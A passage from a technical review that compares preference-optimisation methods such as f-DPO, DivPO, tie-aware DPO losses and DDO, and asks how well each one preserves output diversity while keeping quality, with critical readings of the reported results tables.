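| α-divergence, 0.5 | 2(1 − u^(−1/2)) | 0.9% | 61.7% | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 3.5% | 54.3% | 0.210 |

Even forward KL leaves the minority far less than 20%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence leaves the minority less than reverse KL does. Its f′ cannot rise above log 2 however likely the winner becomes, so the loser's probability has to fall further.

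In training, diversity rose as accuracy fell. Accuracy is presumably the share of test pairs ranked correctly, so guessing would give 50%. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about three points. If so, the forward KL model's 54.3% is not clearly better than guessing. Its answers may be varied only because it learned little from the preferences, but this cannot be determined without diversity scores for the model before training.

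Wang and colleagues also prove that preference training can raise calibration error by at most 2·√(2·KL). Since the error cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below 1/8. In Song and colleagues' DPO runs on summaries, the divergence was between 45 and 69.

### Rare winners and common losers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes how preference pairs are chosen. It samples many responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. Responses scoring within ρ percent of the score range from the top form the good group, and those equally close to the bottom form the bad group. The winner is the rarest response in the good group, and the loser is the most common one in the bad group. DivPO can measure rarity using the model's own probabilities, word frequencies or a language model's judgement. At ρ = 0, it reduces to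 the usual pairing of the best response with the worst.

One task was to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, written in a fixed format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the person "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The paper measures diversity as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. The last column multiplies this by the number of valid outputs in 10,000 attempts:

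| Model | Diversity | Valid outputs | Distinct values per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 1,095 |
| DPO, offline | 20.4% | 99.3% | 2,029 |
| DivPO, offline | 45.0% | 98.7% | 4,444 |
| DPO, online | 8.5% | 99.9% | 854 |
| DivPO, online | 54.1% | 99.8% | 5,403 |

In 10,000 attempts each, offline DPO produced almost twice as many distinct values as the original model, and only online DPO produced fewer than the original. Offline DPO did reduce diversity by the paper's measure, but it also more than doubled the number of valid outputs, and a larger sample contains more repeats.

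DivPO's advantage is large either way, though the format check does not show that the new cities exist. All valid outputs counted as equally good in this task, so most pairs trained the model to prefer the rarer of two valid answers. If the model's initial frequencies determine which answer is rare, the same one is always preferred, and minimising the DPO loss drives the other's probability towards zero. Training therefore has to stop early to leave the two balanced. The online version recalculates rarity as the model changes, so an answer that becomes too common starts to be rejected, which may be why this version did better.

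For another task, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, with a reward score 6.4% lower. The abstract describes this as an increase in story diversity, but the gain was much smaller for full stories, which the untrained Llama model wrote from each model's keywords:

| Source of the keywords | Distinct words in 16 stories | Reward score |
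|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

If we interpolate between the rows for 10% and 20%, DivPO would produce about 770 distinct words at the untrained model's reward score, almost the same as the untrained model's 766. For full stories, DivPO mostly moved along the existing trade-off between quality and diversity.

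Choosing unusual responses risks choosing bad ones. *DIVE* (2025) selects varied examples for preference training, but first removes responses whose embeddings are extreme outliers.

### Ties between equally good responses

A DPO triple always has a winner, even when the two responses are about equally good. Developers often discard such pairs, as Llama 3's developers did. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, keep them and label them as ties.

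The experimenters try two statistical models from around 1970. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, which they set to log 3. The chosen response then wins with probability σ(d − log 3), where d is the gap between the implicit rewards, and two responses with equal implicit rewards tie half the time. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' chances of winning. In both models, training on a pair labelled as a tie moves d towards zero.

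A gap of zero preserves the reference policy's odds, so tie labels can stop training from creating a false preference, but they don't make a rare good answer more common. They also don't weaken real preferences. If many judges compared A and B in the toy case, about half would declare a tie, but the best-fitting gap would still be 0.1.

Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each source sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Training ordinary DPO on the ties as well as the clear pairs made translations worse. The tie-aware losses reached about the same quality as DPO without ties, at a lower KL divergence from the reference policy. Results were similar for summaries of Reddit posts, although a DPO model had picked those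 ties.

Ordinary DPO training produced strong preferences between translations of almost equal quality. On unseen ties at β = 0.1, the standard deviation of d was 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper loss and 2.0 for the Davidson loss. At this β, a gap of 13.2 means that training changed the odds between two nearly equal translations by a factor of e¹³². Removing these arbitrary preferences should help preserve diversity, but a lower KL divergence does not show that it does, and the main experiments did not measure diversity.

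### Several successful branches in agent data

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, train agents on multi-step tasks where success is known only at the end. Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) starts from a successful run, returns to an intermediate state and has a larger expert model propose other actions. The expert then continues from each action to the end of the task, which gives a set of branches from the same state, each labelled as a success or a failure.

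Let q_ref be the reference policy's probabilities on the successful branches, rescaled to sum to one. The target is a flatter version of q_ref, with an exponent κ between 0 and 1:

q(j) ∝ q_ref(j)^κ

If the reference policy favours one successful branch over another by 15 to 1, DDO's target ratio is 3.9 to 1 at the default κ = 0.5 and 1 to 1 at κ = 0. SPL also flattens the reference policy, through its exponent β/α, but does so over all texts. Because DDO flattens it only over successful branches, its target doesn't make nonsense more likely. For a pair of successful branches, DDO's loss pulls the odds towards the finite target ratio. For a success paired with a failure, it is the ordinary DPO loss.

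The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B on a navigation game, a rule puzzle and a simulated online shop, with a 122-billion-parameter expert. All the methods trained on the same branches, which meant adapting DivPO and the tie-aware losses to agent data. In these averages, the last column divides the third by the second:

| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful strategies per attempt | Per success |
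|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reference | 66% | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DivPO, by probability | 69% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Rao-Kupper loss | 65% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 | 0.53 |

DDO found the most strategies per attempt, mainly because it succeeded more often. Per success, it was slightly less varied than the supervised reference on all three tasks, but it kept most of the variety that DPO lost.

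DPO also reached 0.39 strategies per attempt when sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Its success rate fell only from 68% to 67%, although Ko and colleagues write that higher temperatures recover coverage by sacrificing success. So DDO's clearest advantage in this comparison is its higher success rate. The extra strategies were of some use. When the experimenters changed one of the model's actions in the navigation game, DDO recovered 75.2% of the time and DPO 69.7%.

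### Data requirements, costs and missing comparisons

The methods differ greatly in the data they need:

| Method | Data | Reported effect on quality | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPL | Ordinary preference pairs | Single-attempt accuracy on medium GSM8K problems fell from 9.0% to 5.8% at a global temperature of 1.1 | DPO with several sampling rules |
| f-DPO | Ordinary preference pairs | Accuracy fell from 67.2% to 54.3% with forward KL | PPO, DPO |
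| DivPO | Many scored responses per prompt and a measure of rarity | Reward score 6.4% below DPO's on keyword lists | Supervised learning, DPO |
| Tie-aware losses | Pairs marked as wins or ties | About level with DPO on translation and summaries, lower success on agent tasks | DPO |
| DDO | Repeatable tasks and an expert model | Success rate 8 points above DPO's | DPO, DivPO, tie-aware losses |

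Only SPL and f-DPO work on an existing preference dataset without new labels or samples. DDO's data would be hard to collect for chat, where an answer does not simply succeed or fail, and for agents that cannot undo their actions.

None of these main comparisons includes a GFlowNet objective, and the baselines in the GDPO paper included none of these five methods. SPL would be the most informative opponent, because its target is also proportional to a reward:

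R(x,y) = π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x,y)/α)

A GFlowNet trained with this R would have exactly the same target. If r were fitted to the same preference pairs, any difference between the two models would have to come from training. For a fair comparison, the models' answers would also have to match in quality, and it is uncertain whether they did in GDPO's tests against DPO.
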